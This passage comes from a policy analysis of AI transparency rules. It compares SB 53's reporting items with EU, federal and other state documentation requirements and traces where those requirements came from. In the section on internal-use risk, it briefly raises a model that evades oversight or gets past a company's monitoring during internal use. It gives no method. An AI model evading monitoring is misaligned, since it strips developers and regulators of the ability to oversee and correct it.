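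| Outside evaluators | Time and extent of access, independence, and limits on what they could disclose | Extent of their involvement |
| Danger thresholds | Whether the model reached one, and what the developer did | No separate item |
| Decision to release | Reasons, process and limits of the evidence | No separate item |
| System or model card as compliance | Not mentioned | Accepted |
| Risk from internal use | Assessments published | Confidential summaries |
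| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Exception for false statements made reasonably and in good faith | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $10 million, depending on knowledge, danger and repetition | $1 million |

The most important loss for readers is probably the explanation a company would have had to publish of why it considered a model safe enough to release and what its tests could not show. Companies that have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice must write a similar justification in the confidential Model Report, but Californians have no right to read it.

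The July version also had much better questions about outside evaluators. They closely followed the California Report's questions about how much access testers received and whether they could speak freely. Under the final law, a company can report that an outside firm "was involved" without disclosing, for example, that the firm had three days to test and needed permission to publish anything.

Legislators also narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk. The July bill included cyberattacks that a model assists, but the final law includes only those a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to write malicious code but directed the attack itself, the damage would probably not count, even if it exceeded $1 billion.

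Some changes made the law stricter. Frontier developers with revenue of $100 million or less had no reporting duties under the July bill, but now have to publish the seven items. Under the July bill, a company that unknowingly published a report late, without causing harm, would also have had 30 days to fix the problem before facing a fine of at most $10,000. The final law has no such grace period, and a large developer can be fined up to $1 million, although the amount must reflect the severity of the violation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations complained that this was excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

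### Confidential summaries of internal risks

The change to internal-use assessments matters because a model can be dangerous before it is released. A developer may use a new model for months to write code or help train its successor, and a model that evades oversight could do harm in that time. Because the transparency report covers only released models, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July considered publishing internal assessments particularly important, since this would have let experts and the public prepare for such risks.

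Under the final law, only the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of these assessments, and only staff there with a specific need to know may read them. Companies must send the summaries every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another reasonable schedule.

The act lets the office share safety incident reports and whistleblower reports with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but does not list internal-use summaries among the documents it may share. From 2027, the office must also publish an anonymized annual report on incidents. That report does not have to cover internal assessments, so the public may not even learn how many companies have submitted one.

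There are good reasons to keep some of this secret. An assessment might explain how a model could get past a company's monitoring, and it would be reckless to publish that before the company had fixed the problem. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies worried that even the state's copies might attract criminals and foreign governments. But the final law keeps the general findings from the public as well as the specific vulnerabilities. Under the July bill, companies could have published the findings and redacted the vulnerabilities, as the California Report suggested.

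### The case for building on existing cards

The main practical argument for the law is that it adds little work for companies. In July, the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called it "low-burden" and said its demands were minimal compared with what the companies already did voluntarily. A developer with a detailed system card mostly has to check that it includes everything the law requires. Critics can reply that the law will hardly change what companies publish, because most already exceed its requirements.

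Anthropic made the best case for a legal requirement in its letter supporting the bill. As models become more powerful, companies may be tempted to cut back on safety work and disclosure to keep up with competitors, and a legal minimum limits how far they can go. The decline in social media platforms' voluntary reporting after 2021 supports this concern. But the minimum in SB 53 is very low. A company could replace a 200-page system card with a few paragraphs and still comply.

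Supporters also value developers' freedom to improve their methods. The California Report describes methods for evaluating AI as immature and lacking common standards. A test written into law in 2025 might soon be too easy to reveal anything. The California Chamber of Commerce similarly did not want developers to be stuck with a safeguard technique because it was in a published protocol when a better one had become available.

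These are good arguments against naming particular tests in a statute, but not against setting standards at all. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, suggested that an agency could set minimum standards and update them. The group considers SB 53 a good first step but too weak for a federal law. California's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can add items to the report.

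The third advantage is that a large developer now risks a fine if it exaggerates its precautions or breaks its own framework. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that published safety policies could also help judges and juries in later lawsuits decide what counts as reasonable care. Someone harmed by a model cannot sue for SB 53's penalties, but could use the developer's framework as evidence in another case.

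### The case against

Opponents of the light approach object that a developer can comply with the law without doing much about risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that a company could say it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. It could also abandon a commitment by publishing a new framework. Supporters can reply that the company would have to do this publicly and give its reasons, which would alarm customers and legislators. This may deter a well-known company, but is less likely to deter one whose customers care mainly about price.

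The reports are hard to compare because they have no common format. In the act, the California Legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The reports are mandatory, but each company can use its own tests, thresholds and level of detail. Two developers could both report that their models are below the threshold for help with biological weapons, even if one tested whether novices could complete laboratory work with the model's help and the other used a multiple-choice quiz. The committee had warned in July that differences between cards could mislead readers about which models are safer, and the final law does little to prevent this.

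Verification is the most serious weakness. The attorney general has no routine access to test results and would have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers or suspicion. Transformer described the system as more "trust" than "verify". In September, legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so outside testers who might notice a false claim are not covered. The July bill would have delayed compulsory audits until 2030, which already addressed critics' objection that there were too few qualified auditors. California addressed audits in separate laws in 2026.

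Industry groups objected that the bill required too much disclosure. The Chamber of Progress, a technology association, argued in July that detailed reports would help competitors and show attackers a model's weaknesses. The California Chamber of Commerce compared publishing detailed security measures to a bank posting the locations of its cameras online. Legislators responded by asking for summaries and general descriptions instead. The chamber also repeated Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small developers can build dangerous models too. SB 53 has the same compute threshold as SB 1047, which he vetoed, but a mistake about which models to cover does less damage when the law requires a report than when it can block a release.

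The ban on false statements may also make some reports less informative. A company that publishes 50 test results has more statements to defend than one that writes only "the model stayed below our thresholds." The ban also applies to misleading statements, which covers some omissions, and companies that want to appear trustworthy have a reason to publish more. But a cautious lawyer could reasonably advise a developer to include the required items and cut much of the rest.

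## Other US rules that adopted the formats, 2023 to 2026

A federal health agency wrote AI documentation into its rules in December 2023, almost two years before Newsom signed California's SB 53, and Colorado's legislature named model cards in a 2024 act. Since then, a White House office has told federal agencies to request cards from AI vendors, and New York and Illinois have copied most of California's transparency report requirements. Colorado repealed its act before it took effect, and the health agency has proposed to withdraw its requirement.

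### A model card for hospital software

US hospitals and clinics keep patient records in software that can earn federal certification. Certification is voluntary, but it lets a product qualify for incentives in federal programs, according to Healthcare Dive. Some of these products include tools that predict something about a patient, such as the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. ASTP/ONC, the office in the Department of Health and Human Services that runs the certification program, set a documentation requirement for these tools in a rule called HTI-1. It proposed the rule in the Federal Register in April 2023, finalized it that December and applied the requirement from the start of 2025.

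The rule lists 31 "source attributes" in nine groups. These are facts that a supplier must provide about each predictive tool. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reports that ASTP/ONC calls them the "AI model card" requirements. Suppose a company sells record software with Plover, an imaginary tool that warns nurses and doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis.

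| Group | Sample fields | What Plover's maker might write |
|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Developer, source of funding, type of output | We paid for the development ourselves. Plover predicts the risk of sepsis on a scale from 0 to 100. |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users; role in the decision | Plover is for adults on general wards. It informs staff but does not replace their judgement. |
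| Out-of-scope use | Known risks, unsuitable settings and patients | Do not use it for children or in intensive care. |
| Development and inputs | Who was in the training data; whether race, sex or age is an input | We used 200,000 admissions to three city hospitals. Age is an input and race is not. |
| Fairness in development | Steps to reduce bias | We compared missed cases by sex and race, then retrained the model. |
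| External validation | Who tested the tool on outside data, where and how | A university team tested it in two rural hospitals. |
| Measures of performance | Validity and fairness, in the developer's own data and in outside data | Plover found 70% of cases in the city hospitals and 55% in the rural ones. |
| Maintenance | How often the developer checks validity and fairness | We check both every three months. |
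| Updates | How often the developer updates or corrects the tool | We update it once a year. |

A small rural hospital that treats 20 patients with sepsis a month could learn from these answers to expect Plover to miss about nine of them, not the six that the city figure suggests. A model card might have contained the same information, but the developer could also have reported only the city figure of 70%.

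The list shares much with the 2019 model card, including intended uses, unsuitable uses, training data and performance measures. The separate fields for outside data are an improvement because a medical tool often works best in the hospitals that supplied its training data. The maintenance fields are also useful because a tool can become less accurate as patients and treatments change. But the rule doesn't specify how to measure validity or fairness and sets no minimum score, so Plover's maker could choose a flattering measure or complete the card for a poor tool.

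If a supplier lacks some of the information, particularly on external validation, the software must tell the user that it is not available. This is better than the usual practice on Hugging Face, where a developer can leave out a section and readers may not notice. Because a hospital can respond to a missing outside test by doing its own, the requirement also improves on IBM's FactSheets, which let suppliers answer "Proprietary".

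HTI-1 also requires the software to show the answers in plain language to a limited set of identified users at the hospital or clinic, so they are available where staff use the tool. Patients and outside researchers have no right to see them. The requirement covers only tools that a supplier provides as part of its certified software, so a hospital that buys a sepsis tool separately, or builds its own, may have no card for it.

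### Why the agency adopted the fields and now wants to remove them

The agency introduced the requirement because developers had begun to train many decision tools on electronic health records, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026). Digital Health Insights explains that the Biden administration wanted healthcare providers to understand what a tool could and could not do before they used it on patients. A tool that comes with a hospital's record software may look as trustworthy as the rest of the product, even if nobody has tested it on patients like the hospital's.

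In December 2025, the agency proposed HTI-5, a rule that would cut back the certification program by removing 34 of its 60 criteria and revising seven. One revision would "fully remove" the model card requirements, according to ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. HTI-5 would also end the duty to follow certain risk management practices for predictive tools.

The agency expects the cuts as a whole to reduce costs for software developers and healthcare providers. In proposing to cut the model card, it also cited a lack of evidence that the card is clinically useful and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The proposal follows two of President Trump's executive orders, one on general deregulation and one on rules that restrict competition.

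The argument about usefulness has some merit, since a nurse who sees a sepsis warning has no time to read 31 answers, and a card that nobody reads costs money without helping patients. But the requirement had applied for less than a year when the agency proposed to remove it, which left little time to find out whether hospitals used the cards. The most likely readers are also the staff who decide whether to switch a tool on, not nurses. The agency could have kept the fields that matter most to those staff, such as which patients the tool is unsuitable for and how it performed on outside data, and dropped the rest.

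The California Attorney General's letter compares the fields to a nutrition label. Nutrition labels can be wrong, and US inspectors once found incorrect vitamin content on nearly half of the food labels in one sample. Hospitals can notice such errors more easily than shoppers can, because they can compare a tool's predictions with their own patients' outcomes.

Removing the fields would leave a large gap in federal rules. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes them as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) describes them as narrow but among the few federal transparency safeguards for AI in healthcare. HTI-5 was still a proposal in August 2026, so the requirement applies unless a final rule removes it.

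### Colorado's repealed act

Colorado's SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, named the formats in state law. It covered AI systems that play a large part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. A company using such a system would have had to assess its impact, including the risk of discrimination, and would have needed information from the developer to do so. IRMI's *Colorado Artificial Intelligence Law Developer Disclosure Requirements* quotes the clause on how developers should provide that information: "through artifacts such as model cards, dataset cards, or other impact assessments".

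The words "such as" let the developer choose the format, but the developer had to provide whatever the customer needed for its assessment, as far as this was feasible. SB 53 has no such requirement. If the maker of Siskin, the imaginary hiring tool, had sold it to an employer in Denver with a model card that gave only one overall accuracy figure, the card alone would probably not have been enough, because the employer could not have used it to judge whether Siskin rejected too many suitable women.

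The clause never took effect. Colorado's legislature first postponed the developers' duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (*Senate Bill 25B-004*). The act drew strong criticism from industry and a federal lawsuit, and the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer while a replacement was pending (Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*). Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset*, 2026).

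From 1 January 2027, Colorado's new act requires developers to give business customers "technical documentation". The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* lists four subjects it must cover: the tool's intended purposes, the kinds of training data, the tool's known limitations, and how customers should use it and have people review its results. The list does not include test results. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) adds known harmful or inappropriate uses. The act covers hiring, so if Siskin's maker knows that scores are less reliable for people with career breaks, it would have to tell the Denver employer.

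This is still more useful to a customer than the shortest report that SB 53 allows, which need not mention any limitations. The new act also requires some of the content of a model card, without using the term. But a duty to disclose "known" limitations is weak, because a developer that tests less will know of fewer problems. A requirement to report results for particular groups, like the one in the EU's Annex IV, would make it harder for developers to benefit from not testing.

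### Cards for federal buyers

On 11 December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memo M-26-04, which tells federal agencies what to ask for when they buy large language models. It carries out President Trump's policy against "woke AI", which says the government should buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* lists the memo as in force, and it expires on 11 December 2027.

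Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists the documents that agencies must request, including an acceptable use policy, resources for the model's users, and "model, system, and/or data cards". The cards should summarize the training process, describe the risks the vendor found and how it addressed them, and give the model's scores on standard tests. Agencies should also apply the requirements to existing contracts where practicable.

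The memo treats the names of the cards as interchangeable and focuses on their contents, which is sensible because developers use the names inconsistently. Its request also covers the training process, which SB 53 omits, but a summary can be very short. The documents OpenAI published with GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have met much of the request, although they revealed almost nothing about the training data.

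A vendor gives these documents to the agency and does not have to publish them. OMB director Russell Vought also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data, such as model weights, where practicable. Agencies should request enough information to judge whether the vendor's risk management meets the two principles, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. An ordinary card may not help much with this, because scores on mathematics or programming tests don't show whether a model is politically neutral, and the original model card has no dedicated place for results on neutrality.

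Within the same month, the Trump administration asked for cards in government purchasing and proposed to abolish them for health software. Who benefits may explain the difference. Under M-26-04, the government gets information for its own purchases and can refuse to buy without it. HTI-1 makes software companies inform hospitals, many of them private, and the administration regards this as a regulatory burden. But hospitals have a similar need for information and usually much less bargaining power than the government.

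### New York and Illinois follow California

New York and Illinois based their laws on SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The amendment replaced much of its text with California's wording, including the definition of a frontier model, but kept several of New York's own provisions (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

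The table draws on New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Subject | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Published for each new or substantially modified model | California's seven items; for large developers, also its four summaries | The same, with the summaries in a machine-readable format |
| System card or model card accepted | Yes | Yes |
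| Statement that large developers file with the state | Every two years | Every year |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty, for large developers | $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation | The same |
| Independent audit | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Start | 1 January 2027 | Filing from 1 January 2027; framework from 1 January 2028 |

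A developer can therefore write one system card for all three states. This saves work, but it also means that New York and Illinois share the weaknesses of California's list. The two links and 26 words that would satisfy SB 53 for Heron 2, the imaginary frontier model from a company with little revenue, would also satisfy the other two laws. If the company published nothing, it would break all three laws but would not risk these penalties, which apply only to large developers.

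New York's most important addition may be the power it gives a state office to change what developers report. The office, part of the Department of Financial Services, will administer the act, write rules for it and consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that would improve safety and transparency. It could, for example, try to require large developers to describe how much access outside testers had, an item that California's legislators removed from SB 53. California would need a new law to make such a change. New York's wording on additional requirements is broad but vague, and a developer might challenge a rule that went far beyond the act's own list.

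The office will also publish the names of the large developers that have filed statements, so the public can see which companies accept that the law covers them. Each statement must identify the company's major owners and give contacts for official questions, but it contains nothing about particular models. A large developer that operates a frontier model in New York without a current statement risks a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York also requires somewhat more in the frontier AI framework, where large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, whereas California and Illinois ask how they approach it.

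Illinois's main change to the transparency report itself is the machine-readable format, which neither California nor New York requires, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. The format's stated purpose is to help people verify claims about models. A researcher could use software to collect every company's summaries and see what changed from one model to the next. However, the act does not define the format, and a PDF system card may not be enough. The clause that accepts system cards covers the seven items and the four summaries but does not mention the separate format rule. A cautious developer would publish both its system card and a data file containing the summaries.

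Even a data file would not make the summaries comparable. HTI-1 has separate fields for a tool's results in the developer's own data and in outside data, so a hospital can compare two sepsis tools. The Illinois act has no fields within the summaries, so each company can choose what to report, as in California. Fixed fields are easier to design for Plover, which has one task, than for a model that can do thousands. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for AI because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. But a developer could choose its own test and still use standard fields to report the test, its conditions and its result.

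Illinois also requires large developers to summarize the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, but it does not require a framework until 2028. Until then, a company without one could argue that it has nothing to summarize. This should matter little in practice, because California already requires large frontier developers to have a framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the annual audit as the most significant difference between Illinois and the other two states.

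### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would make most of the same list a national rule. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026 with support from both parties. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a public report for each new or substantially modified frontier model. It keeps all of California's seven basic items except the developer's website, and adds a description of any substantial modification. The report would also cover risk assessments, their results and the use of outside evaluators. The risk-assessment requirement applies to every frontier developer, but the assessments depend on a framework that only large developers would need, so it is unclear what a small company would have to report. The summaries would have to be machine-readable, and a new official in the Department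 of Commerce could set a common format. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors' summary mentions "model cards", but the bill's section on these reports has no clause accepting a system card or model card. A developer could presumably still use one that contained everything in the right format. Penalties of up to $1 million a day would apply to small frontier developers too. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own transparency duties for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. In September 2026, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

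## What the law kept, dropped and added

SB 53 names the model card and the system card as acceptable documents. The EU's lists of required documentation mention neither, but Annex IV, the list for high-risk systems, has a counterpart to each of the model card's nine parts. A small developer can satisfy SB 53 by covering only two of those parts.

The table compares what the rules require, not what companies have published. Its rows list the nine parts of the 2019 model card, then what system cards added, then compute and energy. "Public" means the developer must publish the information. "Confidential" means the developer gives it only to authorities or business customers, or keeps it on file for them. "Absent" means the list has no such entry, although a company may provide the information voluntarily or because another law requires it.

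| Content | Annex IV | Model Documentation Form | Model Report | SB 53, all developers | SB 53, large developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Public: contact, release date, languages, outputs | Public: the same |
| Intended use | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Public | Public |
| Factors | Confidential | Absent | Confidential: test settings, not groups | Absent | Absent |
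| Metrics | Confidential | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Absent |
| Evaluation data | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential | Absent | Absent |
| Training data | Confidential | Confidential | Confidential: brief | Absent | Absent |
| Quantitative analyses | Confidential: includes groups | Absent | Confidential: not by group | Absent | Public: summary, not by group |
| Ethical considerations | Confidential | Confidential: data checks only | Confidential: systemic risk only | Absent | Public: summary, catastrophic risk only |
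| Caveats and recommendations | Confidential | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Absent |
| Dangerous-ability tests | Absent | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Public: summary |
| Red teaming | Absent | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Absent |
| Safeguards | Confidential | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Public: summary |
| Outside testers | Absent | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Public: summary |
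| Training compute | Confidential | Confidential | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Energy use | Absent | Confidential | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some cells are matters of judgement. A large developer in California may well mention red teaming in its summary, but the law does not require this. The Model Report also has no separate heading for red teaming, but it must contain all relevant test results, which would include those from red teaming. A company may also choose to publish its Model Report, since the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets companies give the AI Office access through a public link.

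A filled cell does not show how thoroughly a subject is covered. Bommasani and colleagues found that the model card for Meta's Llama 2 had most of the main headings from the 2019 format but left several of the detailed questions under them unanswered. A law that requires developers only to address a heading's subject can lead to the same result.

### How the parts of the model card fared

Only model details and intended use appear in every column, and SB 53 reduces the model details to facts that a product page would contain. Intended use kept more of its content. It takes little effort to write, reveals no secrets and may help a developer blame a customer who ignores it. Product-safety law also relies on it, because a system's intended purpose largely determines whether the AI Act treats the system as high-risk. Since model cards and product-safety law both already included intended use,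 its presence in the laws does not show which of the two lawmakers followed.

The law kept much less of the reporting of results by group. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary language model, finds that the model rates the same CV lower when the name on it is a woman's. The Model Documentation Form has no entry for this finding. If Heron posed systemic risk, its developer would also have to write a Model Report, but discrimination would belong there only if the developer judged it to be a systemic risk. The Code lists non-discrimination among the subjects to consider when looking for such risks. SB 53 would not require the developer to report the finding. However, the maker of Siskin, the hiring tool built on Heron, would need it for its Annex IV file.

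Part of the difference comes from the products. Siskin has one task and affects a recognisable set of people, so its maker can decide which groups to compare. Heron's developer cannot test every group in every possible use. That is a good reason not to demand a full table of results, but it does not justify leaving out differences the developer has already found.

The Form's treatment of test data is stranger. Oliver and Bommasani ask for the size and main characteristics of the data used for "training, testing, and validation", but the Form has no entry for metrics. An authority could therefore learn how many examples Heron's developer tested it on, and in which languages, but not how many Heron got right.

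The EU requires detailed documentation of training data, but most of it is confidential. The public summary is a separate document, and its lack of detail goes back to the negotiations. The European Parliament proposed a recital, reproduced in the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), that called for a summary "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A list of the main data collections and a narrative account of the rest would have been enough. In California, SB 53 has no training data requirement, but AB 2013 requires a separate public summary.

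The 2019 model card had no entry for compute or energy. The EU added compute because it needs the figure to apply its threshold for systemic risk. California's law also has a compute threshold, but doesn't require developers to include the figure in their reports. Neither law has a threshold for energy use. The EU added energy use for a different purpose, but the figure is confidential, so it does little to help customers choose a more efficient model.

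The Model Report includes most of what system cards introduced, often in a stricter form. OpenAI chose to publish pairs of sample answers showing how GPT-4 behaved before and after safety training, but readers had to infer from them what the model should refuse. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter must list the topics on which its model should refuse instructions, so the AI Office can check the model's behaviour against that list. The company must also compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out its full abilities.

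### Three kinds of omission

Some gaps were already in developers' documents when lawmakers started writing. The 2019 model card format included results by group, but most developers on Hugging Face left them out, and OpenAI's GPT-4 system card gave examples instead of error rates. The Model Documentation Form, the Model Report and SB 53 have no entry for such results. SB 53 also omits training data, as the GPT-4 documents did, although California may have left that subject to AB 2013. Developers also disclosed little about how people use a model after its release, and SB 53 doesn't require any disclosure about it.

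Legislators also introduced gaps of their own. The 2019 model card, the White House commitments and the G7 code all included known limitations, but the Form and SB 53's list do not. The omission is particularly odd in the EU, because under Article 53 itself downstream providers should gain a good understanding of a model's limitations. California's legislators also removed two items that were in the July bill, the reasons for releasing a model and the details of outside testers' access. They had examples of both to draw on. The GPT-4 system card, for instance, had described the limits on the tests by the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

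The EU rules also dropped some of the model card's intended readers. Mitchell and colleagues, who proposed the card, hoped that people affected by a model "deployed without their consent" could use its card to understand it and pursue remedies. An applicant whom Siskin rejects is one of these people but has no right to read Siskin's Annex IV file.

The law also filled some gaps in the cards. Annex IV again requires results by group, at least for accuracy. The Form records compute, energy and the checks on training data. The Model Report requires random samples of test output and a justification for release, neither of which was a standard part of a system card. Nearly all of these additions are in confidential documents. SB 53 added little to the content of the cards, but it made some of that content compulsory for large developers and penalized false statements about catastrophic risk.

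### Did lawmakers copy developers?

Similar content does not prove that one text came from another, because two drafters may want the same facts for the same reason. Stronger evidence would be shared wording, a dated amendment, an explicit reference or a person who worked on both texts.

SB 53 explicitly builds on developers' own practice. In the act's findings, the California Legislature states that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The act requires such frameworks and lets developers publish required information in system cards. Large developers must publish summaries covering risk tests, their results and outside evaluators, all subjects familiar from system cards.

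The origin of SB 53's seven basic items is less clear. They were not in the July bill. Four of them (release date, output types, intended uses and restrictions on use) have close counterparts in the EU's Model Documentation Form, which came out on 10 July 2025, before the legislators added the items. The legislators may have borrowed from the Form, but the evidence shows only a resemblance, since the act's findings don't mention the Form and any software company's website contains such facts.

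In their joint paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, Germany and Italy proposed a compulsory model card with contents based on what "we observe today in the industry". Under their proposal, an AI governance body could have checked whether developers applied the cards. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported that the three governments circulated the paper on 18 November 2023.

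A trace of this idea remained in the compromise text of 6 December, where a footnote to the documentation duty included an instruction to add a recital on "the possibility to use model cards". But the final Article 53 and its annexes do not mention the cards. The Act's non-binding Recital 89 mentions them, but only to encourage makers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models to use them.

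The origins of the Code's safety chapter are harder to trace. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the measures in its third draft with what leading companies already did, and collected relevant passages from the companies' public documents. These passages show that a measure had precedents, but they cannot show that the drafters took it from a particular company, and independent researchers had recommended many of the same practices. Companies did have an opportunity to influence the Code, because the December compromise text already allowed the AI Office to invite them to help draft it.

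### Wording inherited from product-safety law

The European Commission's text of Annex IV requires photographs of physical products and their markings, a list of harmonised standards, a declaration of conformity, and test reports signed and dated by the people responsible. No model card contained these items. They come from the technical file for products such as machines and medical devices. Their presence is good evidence that Annex IV was adapted from that file, since a document designed from scratch for language models would have no reason to include photographs.

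The rules for general-purpose models share this inheritance. Annex IV requires the provider to explain its main design choices, what it designed the system to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The annex in the December 2023 compromise repeats this wording for general-purpose models, and the Form still uses almost the same words in its entry on training. For Siskin, the last phrase could refer to the weight the tool gives to experience or qualifications. Heron has 30 billion parameters, and no one could explain the relevance of each. The drafters probably carried the phrase over from Annex IV rather than writing it with language models in mind.

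The Code's safety chapter requires signatories to keep, alongside the Model Report, a description of how software components feed into each other and "integrate into the overall processing". Annex IV uses the same phrase for high-risk systems.

The word "datasheets" in Annex IV suggests that the drafters knew the 2018 research proposal "Datasheets for Datasets", although they could have taken the word from the electronics industry. The requirement to report accuracy by group is even weaker evidence that they drew on research. It resembles the model card's central idea, but lawmakers who wanted to prevent discrimination could have arrived at it without reading the model card paper.

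Later guides can make the connection between model cards and the Act look closer than the record supports. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, matches the sections of a model card to Article 11, Annex IV and the Act's rules on information for deployers. This helps a company that already has a card and needs to start a file, but it does not show that the annex was based on the card. Yang and colleagues point out that existing documentation templates emphasise technical abilities rather than legal duties, which is roughly what one would expect if the two traditions had developed separately.

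Product-safety law also cannot explain what the Form leaves out, because Annex IV has points on accuracy, limitations and the choice of metrics. The rules for general-purpose models reuse the annex's wording on design and data but omit those points for ordinary models.

### What bargaining changed

The negotiations of late 2023 better explain that gap. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributes the resistance of France, Germany and Italy to pressure from their AI companies. It also describes a Commission compromise that kept two tiers of duties but weakened the rules overall. According to a paper from the Council of the EU, this compromise contained "only very limited obligations", but it would still have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate the model as well as document it.

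By 6 December, the duty to evaluate applied only to models with systemic risk, but the article on documentation for all models still referred to "the results of its evaluation". The final Act keeps that reference, although its list of contents for ordinary models has no item for results. Negotiators most likely restricted the duty to models with systemic risk without removing the reference. The order of the drafts fits this explanation, but no public record of the discussion confirms it.

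The energy requirement also changed between drafts. At the end of November, Parliament's negotiators wanted the most capable models to comply with standards for reducing their environmental impact, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The December compromise instead required providers of models with systemic risk to document and report energy consumption. The final Act moved energy consumption to the documentation list for all providers. The requirement therefore covered more companies, but the standards Parliament wanted were dropped and the energy figure became confidential. This item owes little to the model card, although some developers on Hugging Face had been reporting carbon emissions voluntarily.

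Bargaining is easiest to demonstrate in California, where the Assembly committee said the changes to SB 53 were meant to satisfy opponents. It explains why the final reporting requirement covers only the "extent" of outside evaluators' involvement. The requirement itself has a documented source in the California Report. The July version of the bill closely followed that report, and the legislature praised the principles recommended by the report's working group in its findings.

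### Shared authorship

Rishi Bommasani worked on several of these texts. He was first author of the 2024 proposal for transparency reports with 100 items, vice-chair of the group responsible for the EU's Transparency chapter and one of the two lead writers of the California Report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also cites a paper on foundation models under the AI Act that he and three colleagues published in August 2024. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) credits the chairs with including the Model Documentation Form.

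The Form's subjects mostly came from the AI Act's annexes, which the Code could not rewrite, so the Form is not simply his proposal turned into EU practice. The Act already covered energy use, development time and the model's licence when Bommasani and colleagues compared it with their 100 items in early 2024. The proposal specifically criticised policies that asked only for descriptions of a model's abilities, limitations and risks, so if it had determined the Form's content, the Form would probably have included evaluations of them.

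The proposal's influence is more plausible in the design of the Form's questions. Bommasani and colleagues wanted narrow, standardised questions and an explanation of how the developer had calculated each figure. The Form has tick boxes, numerical ranges, fixed units and separate entries for the method of measuring compute and energy. The AI Act is another possible source, because it lets the Commission set methods for measuring and calculating such figures. Until the Commission does so, companies are asked to describe their own methods in the Form. Shared authorship means that the proposal's ideas could have reached the Form, but it doesn't show that any given entry came from them.

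The link is looser in California, where the California Report recommended that developers disclose how they acquire data and what effects their models have after release, but SB 53 requires neither. Bommasani's involvement in both places may explain why the EU and California discussed similar kinds of transparency, but only the negotiations can explain why their final lists of requirements differ so much.

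### What the law took over besides content

The developer writes the document in every column of the table, as with the original model card. The laws kept this arrangement and added penalties for some false statements. They could also have given other people a role in documentation. Bommasani and colleagues describe "ecosystem cards" for datasets, models and products, which people other than the developer can write and maintain. Doctors and patients can report a drug's side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration, whose database held more than 27 million reports by September 2023.

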